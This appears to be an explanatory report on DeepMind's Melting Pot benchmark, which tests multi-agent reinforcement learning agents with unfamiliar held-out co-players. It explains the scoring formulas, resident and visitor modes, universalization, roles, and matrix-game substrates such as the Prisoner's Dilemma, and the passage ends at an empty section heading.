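# Melting Pot and the testing of AI agents with unfamiliar co-players

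## Why cooperation is tested with unfamiliar co-players

Melting Pot is a collection of computer games for testing artificial agents that share a world with other agents. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) released it in July 2021. Researchers train a group of agents on one of the games for as long as they like, then put some of them into the same game with unfamiliar players and measure how much reward the trained agents collect. The games are small two-dimensional worlds where players harvest apples, clean a river, cook meals, claim territory or fight over a flag. In most of them, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

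Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players because an agent that cooperates well with its training partners may cooperate badly with others, and its training score does not measure this.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over millions of steps, training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that uses everything the agent has seen and done so far to give a probability for each action it could take next. An agent's return is the total reward it collects over one episode, or one complete play of the game. Training aims for a high average return.

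In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in the same world, and each one's reward depends on what the others do. The easiest way to provide co-players is self-play, in which an agent practises against copies of itself or a group of agents practises only with its own members. Self-play produced the programs that beat the best human players at Go. But Go is a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Other games are purely cooperative, and all players share one score. Games between these extremes have mixed motives, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. In each cell below, your payoff comes first and the other player's second.

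| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting (5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, 1 instead of 0 if they defect). But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game with this structure is called a social dilemma.

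If the two players meet only once, there is a strong case for defecting. Over many rounds, the best policy depends on the other player. Constant defection earns the most against someone who always cooperates, and also against someone who always defects, though it earns little there. But against someone who starts by cooperating and then copies their opponent's previous move, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 and ten rounds of defection earn 14. So no policy is best against everyone, and a score in such a game means little without knowing who the other players were.

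### What goes wrong with a new partner

Suppose two self-driving cars repeatedly meet head-on on a narrow road during training. Each can swerve to its own right or left, or slow to a crawl. If both swerve right or both swerve left, they pass at speed and earn 1 each. If one swerves right and the other left, they collide and earn 0. A car that slows down is always safe and earns 0.8.

Two cars that train together tend to settle on one side, because that scores highest, and chance events early in training decide which side. Their training score is a perfect 1. If one of them is then matched with a car from another run of the same training program, the two will have learned opposite sides half the time, so the average score drops to 0.5. That is worse than the 0.8 that slowing down would have scored with any partner. The example, though not the numbers, comes from *A New Formalism, Method and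 Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), which uses robots instead of cars.

A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. In the road example, the training data are the partner's habits. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the report on the suite's second version, that researchers who never test for this can think agents are improving when they have only become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior".

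*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured how much reward agents lose when paired with unfamiliar partners. The experimenters trained pairs of agents in several separate runs under identical conditions. They then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run, and compared the combined returns of partners who had trained together with those of partners from different runs, averaging each pair's return over 100 episodes. On one small map of a game called Laser Tag, agents lost an average of 34.2% of their reward when their partner came from another run. In two other games, one of gathering and one of finding a path, changing partners did not reduce reward, presumably because those games do not require the players to coordinate.

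Competing agents can also overfit to the partners they train with. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) studied simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Pairs that trained together learned to collude, and reached 0.669 on an index of collusion. When the experimenters drew 2,000 random matchings of sellers from different pairs, the index fell to 0.134, and in 7.4% of the matchings prices ended up below the level that ordinary competition would produce. The index fell almost as far, to 0.138, for sellers whose original pairs had converged on the same price, so a mismatch in learned prices does not explain the drop. The behaviour that brings a pair back to its price after one seller strays did not carry over to new partners.

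*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a different failure, seen in the first tests on Melting Pot. In two games that reward coordination, agents trained on the group's average reward did about as well in self-play as agents trained on their own reward. With strangers, the scores of the group-reward agents fell closer to those of random play. These agents had only ever met cooperators, so they had learned only to cooperate, and defectors took advantage of them. Agreeing on a convention beforehand would not have helped, because they needed a way to tell whom to trust.

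### Other players as a cheap source of tests

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing a model on data it has not seen. This is fairly easy for image recognition, since someone can always label more photographs. Reinforcement learning needs new environments, and Leibo and colleagues compare building one to designing and programming a new computer game. They mainly argue that multi-agent research can avoid much of this work, because the other players are part of the environment from any one player's point of view.

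A little notation makes the point exact. In a game for two, let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s turns into situation s′ when you take action a and the other player takes action b. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the other player picks b in situation s. Then the world that you actually face is

Q(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over every action b.

If the other player has a memory, π also depends on the history, but the idea is the same. P contains the map, the rules and the physics. Replacing the other player leaves P unchanged but changes Q, and with it the best action. On the narrow road, swerving right is worth 1 and swerving left is worth 0 if the partner swerves right, and the values are reversed if the partner swerves left.

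One game can provide many tests, one for each interesting set of co-players. Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train co-players to behave in a chosen way. They keep these co-players away from the agents under test while those agents are being trained, much as the curators of an image benchmark hold back the test images. Leibo and colleagues call the game the substrate, and a substrate with a set of held-out co-players a scenario. In 2021 they built more than 80 scenarios from 21 substrates.

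This saves only some of the work, because someone still has to design each co-player's behaviour, train it and check the result. The tests also change only the co-players. Agents have unlimited practice on the map beforehand, so a good score doesn't show how well they would cope with a new map. DeepMind's launch post, *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes physical variation, such as a change of weather or lighting, from social variation, a change in how others behave. It describes social variation, the only kind Melting Pot tests, as at least as important and much less studied.

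The 2021 paper explains what the scenarios ought to measure through a manufacturer of self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and competitors' vehicles, or so popular that they soon make up most of the traffic. The proportion could even change from one day to the next, if a competitor recalled its product or a government banned human driving. Leibo and colleagues draw three requirements from this, which apply to single cars and to groups of cars from the fleet:

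1. They must do well in situations where each one's result depends on the others. Every car wants to get its own passenger home fast, but if all of them push for this the road clogs and everyone is late.
2. They must deal effectively with individuals that they did not meet in training, who may well be human.
3. They must give an acceptable answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

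The last requirement catches faults that the others can miss. A car that always forces its way into a merging lane may do very well while it is rare and everyone else yields, but traffic stops when the road is full of such cars. An agent could therefore pass every test as a lone newcomer and still be unsuitable for widespread use.

Agapiou and colleagues add broader motives. They want researchers who build new capabilities to face the social consequences early, in simulation, instead of leaving them to other specialists after deployment. They also think that social skill is what sets human intelligence apart, and write that our perception, memory and planning are "nothing special for a mammal of our size". That view of human planning is contestable, but the case for testing with strangers does not depend on it. The suite is named for its mixing of populations, which they liken to people of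 many cultures immigrating to the same place.

### Earlier tests with strangers

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known forerunner around 1980. He invited researchers to send in programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played all the entries against one another, so a good entry had to cope with whatever the other entrants had written. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

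Later, teams that built agents for Capture the Flag and for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II measured progress against opponents kept out of training, and their agents went on to beat human professionals. But the teams used these opponents to check their own systems and did not turn them into a benchmark that others could use.

The most closely related problem is zero-shot coordination, where "zero-shot" means without any further learning once the test begins. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the problem as building agents that can work with partners they have never seen. Researchers usually measure success by cross-play, which pairs agents from independent training runs. Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play, which uses the known symmetries of a game. On the narrow road, left and right are mirror images,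 so the trainer can randomly swap them for the car's partners. Swerving then earns 0.5 on average and slowing down earns 0.8, so the car learns to slow down. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, agents trained by other-play scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did. In preliminary results, they also scored higher with human partners.

Zero-shot coordination is a narrower problem than the one Melting Pot tests. Its players share one goal, so they don't have to worry about exploitation, and the unfamiliar partner normally comes from the same training method, which represents people who share a general approach to a problem. Melting Pot's held-out players can have quite different aims from the agents under test, including aims that harm them. Research on zero-shot coordination continues, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026)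 trains agents to settle on a shared choice by reading one another's attention.

### From 2021 to 2026

DeepMind released version 1.0 of Melting Pot on 16 July 2021 and version 2.0, with more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, on 26 November 2022. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, a copy of the project's release notes, version 2.0 replaced every substrate, scenario and held-out player of the first version, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. In 2023 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a contest on the suite, and the contest's scenarios joined the public release in June 2024. A 2024 contest moved to Concordia, a framework in which language-model agents interact through text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) studies that kind of test.

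Melting Pot still gets upkeep in 2026, but it does not seem to be growing. Its releases have added no new scenarios since those for the contest in June 2024. Version 2.4.0, released on 19 December 2024, fixed one faulty contest scenario and removed a duplicate. An undated entry on the package tracker DepScope, *dm-meltingpot*, lists it as the current version. The software index Ecosyste.ms showed an open repository in August 2025, but automated accounts had made 43 of the previous year's 44 proposals for code changes. A less reliable directory, MeshKore's *meltingpot* (2026), dates the latest activity to 9 April 2026. The best evidence of maintenance is for DeepMind Lab2D, the engine Melting Pot runs on. DeepMind offers builds of it for Python versions up to 3.14, and the Python package index verified their signatures on 28 September 2026. In the project's description, Google DeepMind promises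 to extend the suite "in the coming years" and adds that it is not an officially supported Google product.

Researchers still use Melting Pot. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) ran its method for giving game characters distinct personas on three of the substrates in version 2.4.0. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) used the suite for its original purpose, testing agents in a two-player version of the Coop Mining substrate with three of the official held-out players, which the agents had not trained with.

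## Composing a test from focal and background players

In a Melting Pot test, the agents that trained together on a substrate form the focal population, and the held-out co-players, all of them bots, form the background population. Melting Pot compares multi-agent population learning algorithms (MAPLAs), Leibo and colleagues' term for any training process that yields a group of agents able to act together.

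Testing follows the same steps in every scenario:

1. The evaluator looks up which places in the game go to focal players and which go to bots.
2. For each place, the evaluator draws a policy at random from the focal or the background population.
3. The players play one episode, and nobody updates any policy along the way.
4. The evaluator adds up each focal player's reward and averages these totals over the focal players.

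The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 over many episodes and takes the average.

Agents can still adapt during an episode despite the ban on learning in step 3. Because a policy takes the whole episode so far into account, an agent can respond to neighbours who keep cleaning the river by picking apples. But it cannot improve its policy by training against these neighbours over many episodes.

The test relies on researchers' honesty to keep the bots out of their agents' training. The bots come with the public software, and training on a scenario is technically easy. Leibo and colleagues deliberately trained a separate set of agents on the scenarios to estimate the highest achievable score.

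### The game without its players

Leibo and colleagues define a substrate as a partially observable general-sum Markov game for N players. Such a game has these parts:

- S is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment.
- A is the set of actions. All players act at once, and the list of their choices, a = (a₁, …, a_N), is the joint action.
- T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state when the players take joint action a in state s.
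- R(s, a, i) is the reward that player i then receives.
- X is the set of observations, and O(s, i) is the observation that player i gets in state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the joint action. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards can add up to any total, so one player's gain need not be another's loss. "Partially observable" means that player i sees an observation O(s, i) rather than the full state s. In most substrates this is an 88-by-88-pixel image of an 11-by-11-square window, which shows nine rows ahead of the player, one row behind and five columns to either side. An apple picker may therefore not see a river at the other end of the map filling with dirt.

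The agents also aren't told the rules, so they have to learn by trial and error that apples give reward and that dirt in the river stops apples from growing.

Observations and actions differ between substrates, so a policy trained on one does not carry over to the next. Researchers therefore train a new population for each. AIcrowd, the website that ran the 2023 contest, asked entrants for one population per substrate and tested it on all of that substrate's scenarios. Its members were not told which mixture of players they were in.

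### Who fills each place

A scenario's mixture is a list with one entry per place, c = (c₁, …, c_N), where cᵢ is 1 if a focal player fills place i and 0 if a bot does. The number of focal players, m, is the number of ones in the list. In a four-player game, c = (1, 1, 0, 0) gives the first two places to focal players.

A population, in this notation, is a probability distribution over policies. Let f(π) be the chance of drawing policy π from the focal population, and g(π) the chance of drawing it from the background population. The evaluator fills place i by drawing from

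hᵢ(π) = f(π)^cᵢ · g(π)^(1 − cᵢ).

The exponents select either f or g. Any number to the power 1 is itself, and any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so hᵢ equals f when cᵢ = 1 and g when cᵢ = 0. The evaluator makes each draw independently.

The score is the focal per-capita return:

R̄(f | M, c, g) = (1/m) · Σ cᵢ · E[Rᵢ(π₁, …, π_N | M)], summed over the places i = 1 to N.

M is the substrate, and Rᵢ is the expected total reward of the player in place i when policies π₁ to π_N fill the places. E is the average over the random draws of policies. Multiplying by cᵢ removes the bots from the sum, and dividing by m gives the average per focal player. The bots still affect the score by changing the focal players' rewards. Mathematically, they are now part of the world, as the other player was in the two-player formula for Q, so the focal players face a new m-player game.

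Suppose that four players with c = (1, 1, 0, 0) end an episode with returns of 10, 6, 2 and 2. Three averages are possible:

| Average over | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Focal players | (10 + 6) / 2 | 8 |
| Bots | (2 + 2) / 2 | 2 |
| Everyone | (10 + 6 + 2 + 2) / 4 | 5 |

Melting Pot's score for this episode is 8. If another focal population earned 7 per player in the same scenario and the bots also earned 7 each, the average over all players would rise from 5 to 7, but the score would fall from 8 to 7. Melting Pot would rank the population that left the bots poorer above the one that shared with them. The score also does not measure how evenly the focal players share with each other, since returns of 16 and 0 for the two of them would also give 8.

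There are still good reasons to leave the bots' rewards out of the score. Agapiou and colleagues point out that all players' rewards always sum to zero in a purely competitive game, so the total could not rank anyone. When one focal player joins fifteen bots, an average over everyone would mostly reflect how well the bots play. Leibo and colleagues suggest using the bots' average as a secondary measure, to detect harm to outsiders.

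The formula averages over the choice of bots as well as the choice of focal players, so a single episode provides only one sample. The software has drawn new bots at the start of every episode since version 2.1.0, according to release notes copied by Ecosyste.ms.

### Residents and visitors

Leibo and colleagues call a scenario resident mode when focal players outnumber bots and visitor mode when bots outnumber focal players. Resident mode mostly tests whether the cooperation a population has built up survives the presence of a few strangers. Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can recognise and follow the customs of an unfamiliar majority.

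The right behaviour in resident mode can be the opposite of the right behaviour in visitor mode. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players grow berries, which ripen faster the more plants share one colour. In one scenario from the 2021 suite, a single bot that keeps replanting bushes green joins a population that prefers red. The residents should zap the bot with a beam that temporarily freezes it. In another scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green as fast as they can. The visitors should give up on red, because insisting on it would only slow everyone's harvest.

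Agents that score alike in one mode can also score differently in the other. Clean Up is a seven-player game in which apples stop growing when the river gets too dirty, and players are rewarded for picking apples but not for cleaning. The figures below are raw returns from the 2021 experiments for two algorithms, OPRE and V-MPO. OPRE was designed for games with several agents, and here each OPRE agent trained on its own reward. V-MPO is a general-purpose algorithm, and here its agents trained on the group's average reward.

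| Clean Up test | Focal players | Bots | OPRE, own reward | V-MPO, group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7 | 0 | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Visiting bots that mostly clean | 3 | 4 | 330.6 | 354.5 |
| Hosting bots that never clean | 4 | 3 | 0.0 | 28.4 |

As visitors, the two populations score almost equally well. The bots keep the river clean, so a visitor does best by eating, which even agents that never learned to clean can do. The OPRE agents earn nothing in the other two tests, where someone from their own population would have to clean. A high score in visitor mode can therefore be due mainly to the bots' cleaning. The scenario is still useful because it reveals the opposite fault, cleaning out of habit when the time would be better spent eating.

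Raw returns also depend heavily on how much reward a situation offers. In Allelopathic Harvest, OPRE agents earned 61.4 among themselves and 140.3 as visitors to a group of twelve green-planting bots, presumably because the bots did so much planting. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescale returns before comparing scenarios.

Resident mode tests an additional skill when the focal players can hurt one another. In one scenario of the prisoner's dilemma game, six focal players play with two bots that always cooperate. The focal players score more by defecting against the bots, but if they defect against everybody, they also hurt one another and lower their average score. To do well, they have to tell the bots apart from the other focal players by their colour and behaviour.

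Many scenarios have equal numbers of focal players and bots, and the 2021 scenario list labels these half-and-half. This is the only possible mixture in a two-player game. In team games, the test also depends on which places the focal players take. Suppose that places 1 to 4 form the red team in Capture the Flag and places 5 to 8 the blue team. With c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), four agents that trained together face four unfamiliar opponents, so the scenario tests whether their teamwork holds up against a new style of play. With c = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), each team would have two focal players and two bots. The designers corrected the focal places in their team-against-team games in version 1.0.3 of the software. They instead test cooperation with unfamiliar teammates in a visitor scenario that places one focal player and three bots against four other bots.

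### When everyone is the same

The universalization test uses no bots at all. The evaluator draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every place, then repeats this with new draws. The score is

(1/N) · Σ E[Rᵢ(π, π, …, π | M)], with the single policy π drawn from f.

This differs from self-play, where different members of the population fill the places. If a population has only one policy, the two scores are the same.

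The test applies the last of the three requirements from the self-driving car example. Leibo and colleagues note that people, at least in some cultures, reason this way when making moral judgements. In Clean Up, the test catches agents that only eat, because the river becomes polluted if everyone does so, and agents that only clean, because then nobody collects the apples. In the shared-orchard games, it catches agents that take more than their share, even though a few such agents may do no harm.

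The most striking result comes from Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, a game in which players carry molecules around and bring them together to start reactions. Two separate cycles of reactions produce food, which gives reward when eaten. Both cycles need energy, which drains away over time. Players can make new energy only by combining by-products from both cycles, so the group has to keep both running. The designers trained some bots to run only cycle A and others to run only cycle B. OPRE's raw returns in 2021 were as follows.

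| Who fills the places | OPRE's return per focal player |
|---|---|
| Different members of the focal population (self-play) | 237.9 |
| Half focal players, half bots that run cycle A | 165.7 |
| Half focal players, half bots that run cycle B | 139.1 |
| Focal players and one bot that runs either cycle | 177.6 |
| A minority of focal players among bots of both kinds | 138.6 |
| Copies of one focal policy (universalization) | 1.5 |

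The agents keep more than half of their self-play return in every scenario with strangers, but lose over 99% of it when one policy controls every player. Leibo and colleagues conclude that some agents had learned specialised policies that relied on other players to fill the remaining roles. If every player runs cycle A, cycle B produces no by-products, the energy runs out and both cycles stop.

OPRE's population probably had no all-rounder, since its average was only 1.5. If one of eight policies had copies that could earn 100 each, the average would be 12.5 even if the other seven earned nothing. Scores also fell with other algorithms, from 185.6 to 6.9 for V-MPO agents trained on their own reward and from 82.3 to 0.5 for agents trained with A3C, another general-purpose method. In the related game Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction, however, the same kind of V-MPO agents earned 177.6 in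 self-play and 138.0 as copies of one policy, so a game can require several jobs without producing narrow specialists.

This test needs no bots, so a researcher could train agents on it, but it would then no longer measure how they handle something new. Leibo and colleagues included it because it helps researchers find out why a population fails.

Universalization is less prominent in later versions of Melting Pot. Leibo and colleagues' 2021 launch post listed it as one of three things the suite measures, but Google DeepMind's current description of the project lists only the other two. The 2022 report's account of the protocol also describes only the resident and visitor modes.

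### Why a fixed division of labour scores badly

A population of specialists can lose reward even without the universalization test, because the evaluator draws each focal player independently. In a two-player game, for example, each player might earn 10 if one cleans and the other harvests, and nothing otherwise. If training produces one cleaner and one harvester and always pairs them, each earns 10. At test time, two independent draws produce one of each only half the time, so the average reward falls to 5 per player.

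The chance of drawing a complete set of specialists falls quickly as the number of jobs grows. If eight specialists each have a different job, the chance that eight independent draws produce each of them exactly once is 8!/8⁸, or about 0.24%. In the baseline experiments of Agapiou and colleagues, each agent filled at most one place per episode during training, but the same agent could fill several during testing.

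Leibo and colleagues chose this rule because they want agents to be generalists and, where a game calls for specialists, they want the population to have several of each kind. In an eight-player game with two jobs, if half of the population is trained for each job, eight independent draws all land on the same job in only 1 case out of 128. Such a population would pass nearly all tests with independent draws and fail the universalization test completely. OPRE's scores are close to this pattern.

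Melting Pot is built for cases like that of the car manufacturer in the 2021 paper, which cannot control which of its cars meet at a junction. The rule can seem harsh for a company that sends out a team of robots, since it can normally choose one of each kind. It would be odd to mark that team down because a random draw might have picked three drivers and no loader.

Players can still divide the work if they do so during the episode. One Clean Up scenario places three focal players among four bots that clean for 250 steps, eat for 250 steps, and repeat. The best focal players clean while the bots eat and eat while the bots clean. Their trainers could not have assigned these shifts beforehand because they did not know the bots' schedule.

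### Roles in version 2.0

The 2021 protocol fully supported only games in which all players have the same kinds of observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues added roles to support games in which players differ. The player in place i has a role rᵢ, which determines what that player can observe and do. In the new version of Allelopathic Harvest, for example, a player's role determines which berries are worth 2 instead of 1. By default, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green.

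In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues generate substrates with a function they call a substrate factory. The researcher gives it a list of roles, r = (r₁, r₂, …), and it returns a game with one place for each role. The list can vary in length within limits, so the same factory can produce games with different numbers of players. A focal population is now a distribution that depends on the role, f(π | r), and the evaluator fills each focal place by drawing from the policies for its role. Background bots are drawn the same way, from g(π | r).

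During training, researchers can use the factory to build as many games as they like, but they do not know which list of roles a scenario will use, how many places will go to focal players or which bots will fill the rest. Agents may therefore train in groups with evenly mixed preferences and then be tested in lopsided ones. In one scenario of the new Allelopathic Harvest, all four focal players prefer red and the twelve bots plant green. In another, fourteen focal players, most of whom prefer red, are joined by two bots.

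Roles relax the rule against specialists. In the baseline experiments each agent always trained in the same role, so a population could contain experts for every role, and the evaluator would place them in the roles they had trained for. The independent draws still hinder division of labour among players who share a role.

Roles may have made universalization harder to apply, because two roles can have different sets of actions, and then one policy cannot fill every position.

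### What agents may see during training

Agapiou and colleagues write that "anything goes" when training agents for Melting Pot, as long as nobody trains on the test set. They allow this because all agents face the same test scenarios and because they do not want to limit researchers' inventiveness. Researchers may also use privileged information, which a player could not know in the actual game. For example, they may change the substrate during training so that agents receive their co-players' observations and rewards.

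Such information can make learning much easier. Many reinforcement learning methods train an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, training makes that action more likely. The reward still to come depends on what the other players are doing, so a critic that sees their observations, as OPRE's does, can give better estimates. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the actor chooses actions using its own observations.

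Extra information available during training can hurt an agent's test performance if the actor itself uses it. An agent in Clean Up, for example, might decide whether to clean based on the exact positions of the other six players. In a test scenario it sees only its own small window, so it no longer has the information its decisions depended on. Leibo and colleagues allow this design but expect such agents to generalize poorly, which would show in their scenario scores without any rule about training.

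## Choosing the games: the social situations Melting Pot covers

A game can test a social skill only if agents have a use for that skill in it. Capture the Flag with unfamiliar teammates is a good test of teamwork, but it can't test restraint, whichever bots are used, because the players share no resource that they could use up. So the researcher has to choose the substrate before the bots.

The games take two to sixteen players. The suite grew from 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios in 2021 to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios in version 2.0, although Agapiou and colleagues describe only 49 substrates individually. Few projects need them all. For example, the 2023 contest used four.

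DeepMind (2021) presented the suite as a test of cooperation, competition, deception, reciprocation, trust and stubbornness. The 49 games fall roughly into eight groups by the main skill they require. The numbers in brackets are counts of maps or versions.

| Group | Substrates in version 2.0 | What agents need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Running with Scissors (3), Paintball (2), Predator Prey (4), Hidden Agenda | Outguess or outfight opponents, often as a team |
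| Shared interest | Collaborative Cooking (7), Chemistry (4), Pure Coordination (2), Rationalizable Coordination (2), Stag Hunt (2), Daycare | Divide work or make matching choices |
| Public goods | Clean Up, Externality Mushrooms | Bear a cost that benefits everybody |
| Shared resources | Commons Harvest (3), Factory of the Commons | Leave enough for later |
| Conventions | Allelopathic Harvest, Bach or Stravinsky (2), Fruit Market | Reach agreement when tastes differ |
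| Property | Territory (3) | Settle borders and keep to them |
| Partner choice | Boat Race, Coop Mining, Gift Refinements | Find someone worth working with |
| Reciprocity | Prisoner's Dilemma (2), Chicken (2), Coins | Respond well to cooperators and defectors |

Many games would fit in more than one row. Both Melting Pot reports include a more detailed table that marks each substrate for features such as reciprocity, deception, free riding and stubbornness, and both warn that it is only a rough guide and not a theory of social situations. For example, the 2021 table marks Clean Up as a game in which the players' common interests outweigh their conflicting ones, but the text of the same paper says the opposite. The scenario descriptions are a better basis for choosing games, since they describe what the bots do and how a good agent would respond.

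### From payoff matrix to game world

Fifteen of the 49 substrates have "in the Matrix" in their names. They all work the same way, turning the payoff table of a game like the prisoner's dilemma into a place where players walk around. The map holds objects of two or three colours, and each colour stands for one option in the payoff table, such as cooperate or defect. Players pick up objects, then fire a beam at someone to start an encounter. Both players' rewards depend on the objects the two are carrying.

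Let ρᵢ be the number of objects of colour i that a player carries, and K the number of colours. The game turns this inventory into a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities for the K options:

vᵢ = ρᵢ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K).

The player who fires the beam is the row player and the one who is hit is the column player. If A_row(i, j) is the row player's payoff when row plays option i and column plays option j, and A_col(i, j) is the column player's payoff, then

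r_row = Σ v_row,i · A_row(i, j) · v_col,j

r_col = Σ v_row,i · A_col(i, j) · v_col,j,

summed over every pair of options i and j. The game doesn't roll dice to pick an option. Each player receives the average payoff that the two mixtures would produce.

The Prisoner's Dilemma version uses the payoffs from the first table of this report. Players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Every player starts with one object of each colour. Suppose Ana picks up three "cooperate" objects and Ben picks up three "defect" objects. Ana's inventory is then (4, 1), so her mixture is 80% cooperate and 20% defect. Ben's inventory is (1, 4), so his mixture is 20% cooperate and 80% defect.

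- Ana receives 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.84.
- Ben receives 0.8 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.84.

The same calculation for the other combinations gives this table, with Ana's reward first:

| | Ben picks up 3 "cooperate" | Ben picks up 3 "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana picks up 3 "cooperate"** | 2.76, 2.76 | 0.84, 3.84 |
| **Ana picks up 3 "defect"** | 3.84, 0.84 | 1.56, 1.56 |

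The dilemma survives in a milder form. Defecting still pays more whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection.

Having to walk around and collect objects adds decisions that the payoff table lacks. Committing to an option takes time, because a player who has picked up n objects of one colour in a two-colour game plays the matching option with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 67% after one object, 80% after three and 86% after five. Players can see their own inventory but nobody else's, so they can only learn what someone is about to do by watching what they pick up or noticing which objects are gone. Objects can also run out when many players want the same colour.

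Most of these games have a Repeated version for two players and an Arena version for eight, who can choose whom to approach. After an encounter, both players leave the map for 5 steps in Repeated games and 50 steps in Arena games, then return with a fresh inventory. Trained pairs usually meet more than 50 times in a Repeated episode.

The payoffs determine which skill a game tests. Three of the two-option games differ only in four numbers:

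| Your payoff when | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| You cooperate, the other does not | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| You do not, the other cooperates | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better whatever the partner does, so an agent gains nothing from reading its partner's intentions, even perfectly. Reading them helps a great deal in Chicken, where the best move is the opposite of the partner's, and in Stag Hunt, where the best move is the same. Chicken and Stag Hunt are therefore better tests of how well an agent reads its partner's intentions.

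The rules of these games changed between the two versions. In the 2021 version, defecting on a cooperator earned 4 instead of 5, most inventories started empty, and only the player with the smaller reward left the map, for 200 steps.

### Strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Arena version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has six scenarios, and the bots in them are unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors or grim reciprocators. A grim reciprocator cooperates until a partner has defected against it a set number of times, then defects for the rest of the episode.

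One focal player among seven unconditional cooperators earns the most by always defecting. People disagree about whether such exploitation should count as success. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the focal player cannot know at the start what kind of players the others are. But it becomes fairly obvious that nobody else is defecting, because the seven bots all collect "cooperate" objects, which often run out on the map. The shortage also makes it difficult to cooperate.

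When seven focal players meet a single unconditional cooperator, most of their reward depends on how well they cooperate among themselves. With six focal players and two unconditional defectors, the best plan is to cooperate with everyone at first and then defect only against those who have defected, which requires the players to keep track of individuals.

The remaining three scenarios use grim reciprocators. In the first, one focal player joins seven bots that start defecting after a single defection against them. In the second, one focal player joins seven bots that do so after two defections, and in the third, three focal players join five bots that do so after one, two or three. The best response in all three is to cooperate. In principle, a focal player could defect once without retaliation against each bot that tolerates one defection, but nothing distinguishes these bots from the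 ones that tolerate none.

Grim reciprocators are hard to tell from unconditional cooperators because both behave identically until someone defects on them. Over ten encounters with one partner, with both players fully committed to their choices, constant cooperation earns 30 against either kind. Constant defection earns 50 against an unconditional cooperator, but only 14 against a grim reciprocator that turns after one defection, the same as against tit-for-tat. If p is the chance that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns more on average than constant cooperation only when 50p + 14(1 − p) exceeds 30, which requires p > 4/9.

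In the eight-player game, a single defection could end cooperation in the whole group. Leibo and colleagues explain that once a player provoked the grim reciprocators in their 2021 scenarios, these bots defected on everyone, which set off other bots. Those episodes always lasted 1,000 steps, and the advice was to cooperate until near the end and then defect, when no time remained for retaliation. This is harder in the 2022 version because agents can't tell which encounter is their last. From step 1,000 onwards, the episode has a 10% chance of ending after every 100 steps.

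The two-player version has ten scenarios with a wider range of partners. Some play tit-for-tat, and some play it with occasional unprovoked defections. A focal agent that copies every one of those defections gets stuck in alternating retaliation, so it needs to forgive now and then. Other partners defect from the start but switch to tit-for-tat if the focal agent punishes them by defecting. They are a demanding test because the agent has to defect, notice the switch, and then start to cooperate, while against an unconditional defector, who opens with the same moves, it should keep defecting to the end.

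Coins, another two-player game, creates a similar dilemma without a payoff matrix. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The bots include reciprocators that forgive up to two thefts within 150 steps, and harsher ones that respond to the first. Some of them have a spiteful phase in which they prefer to take the focal player's coins.

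### Clean Up: who does the cleaning?

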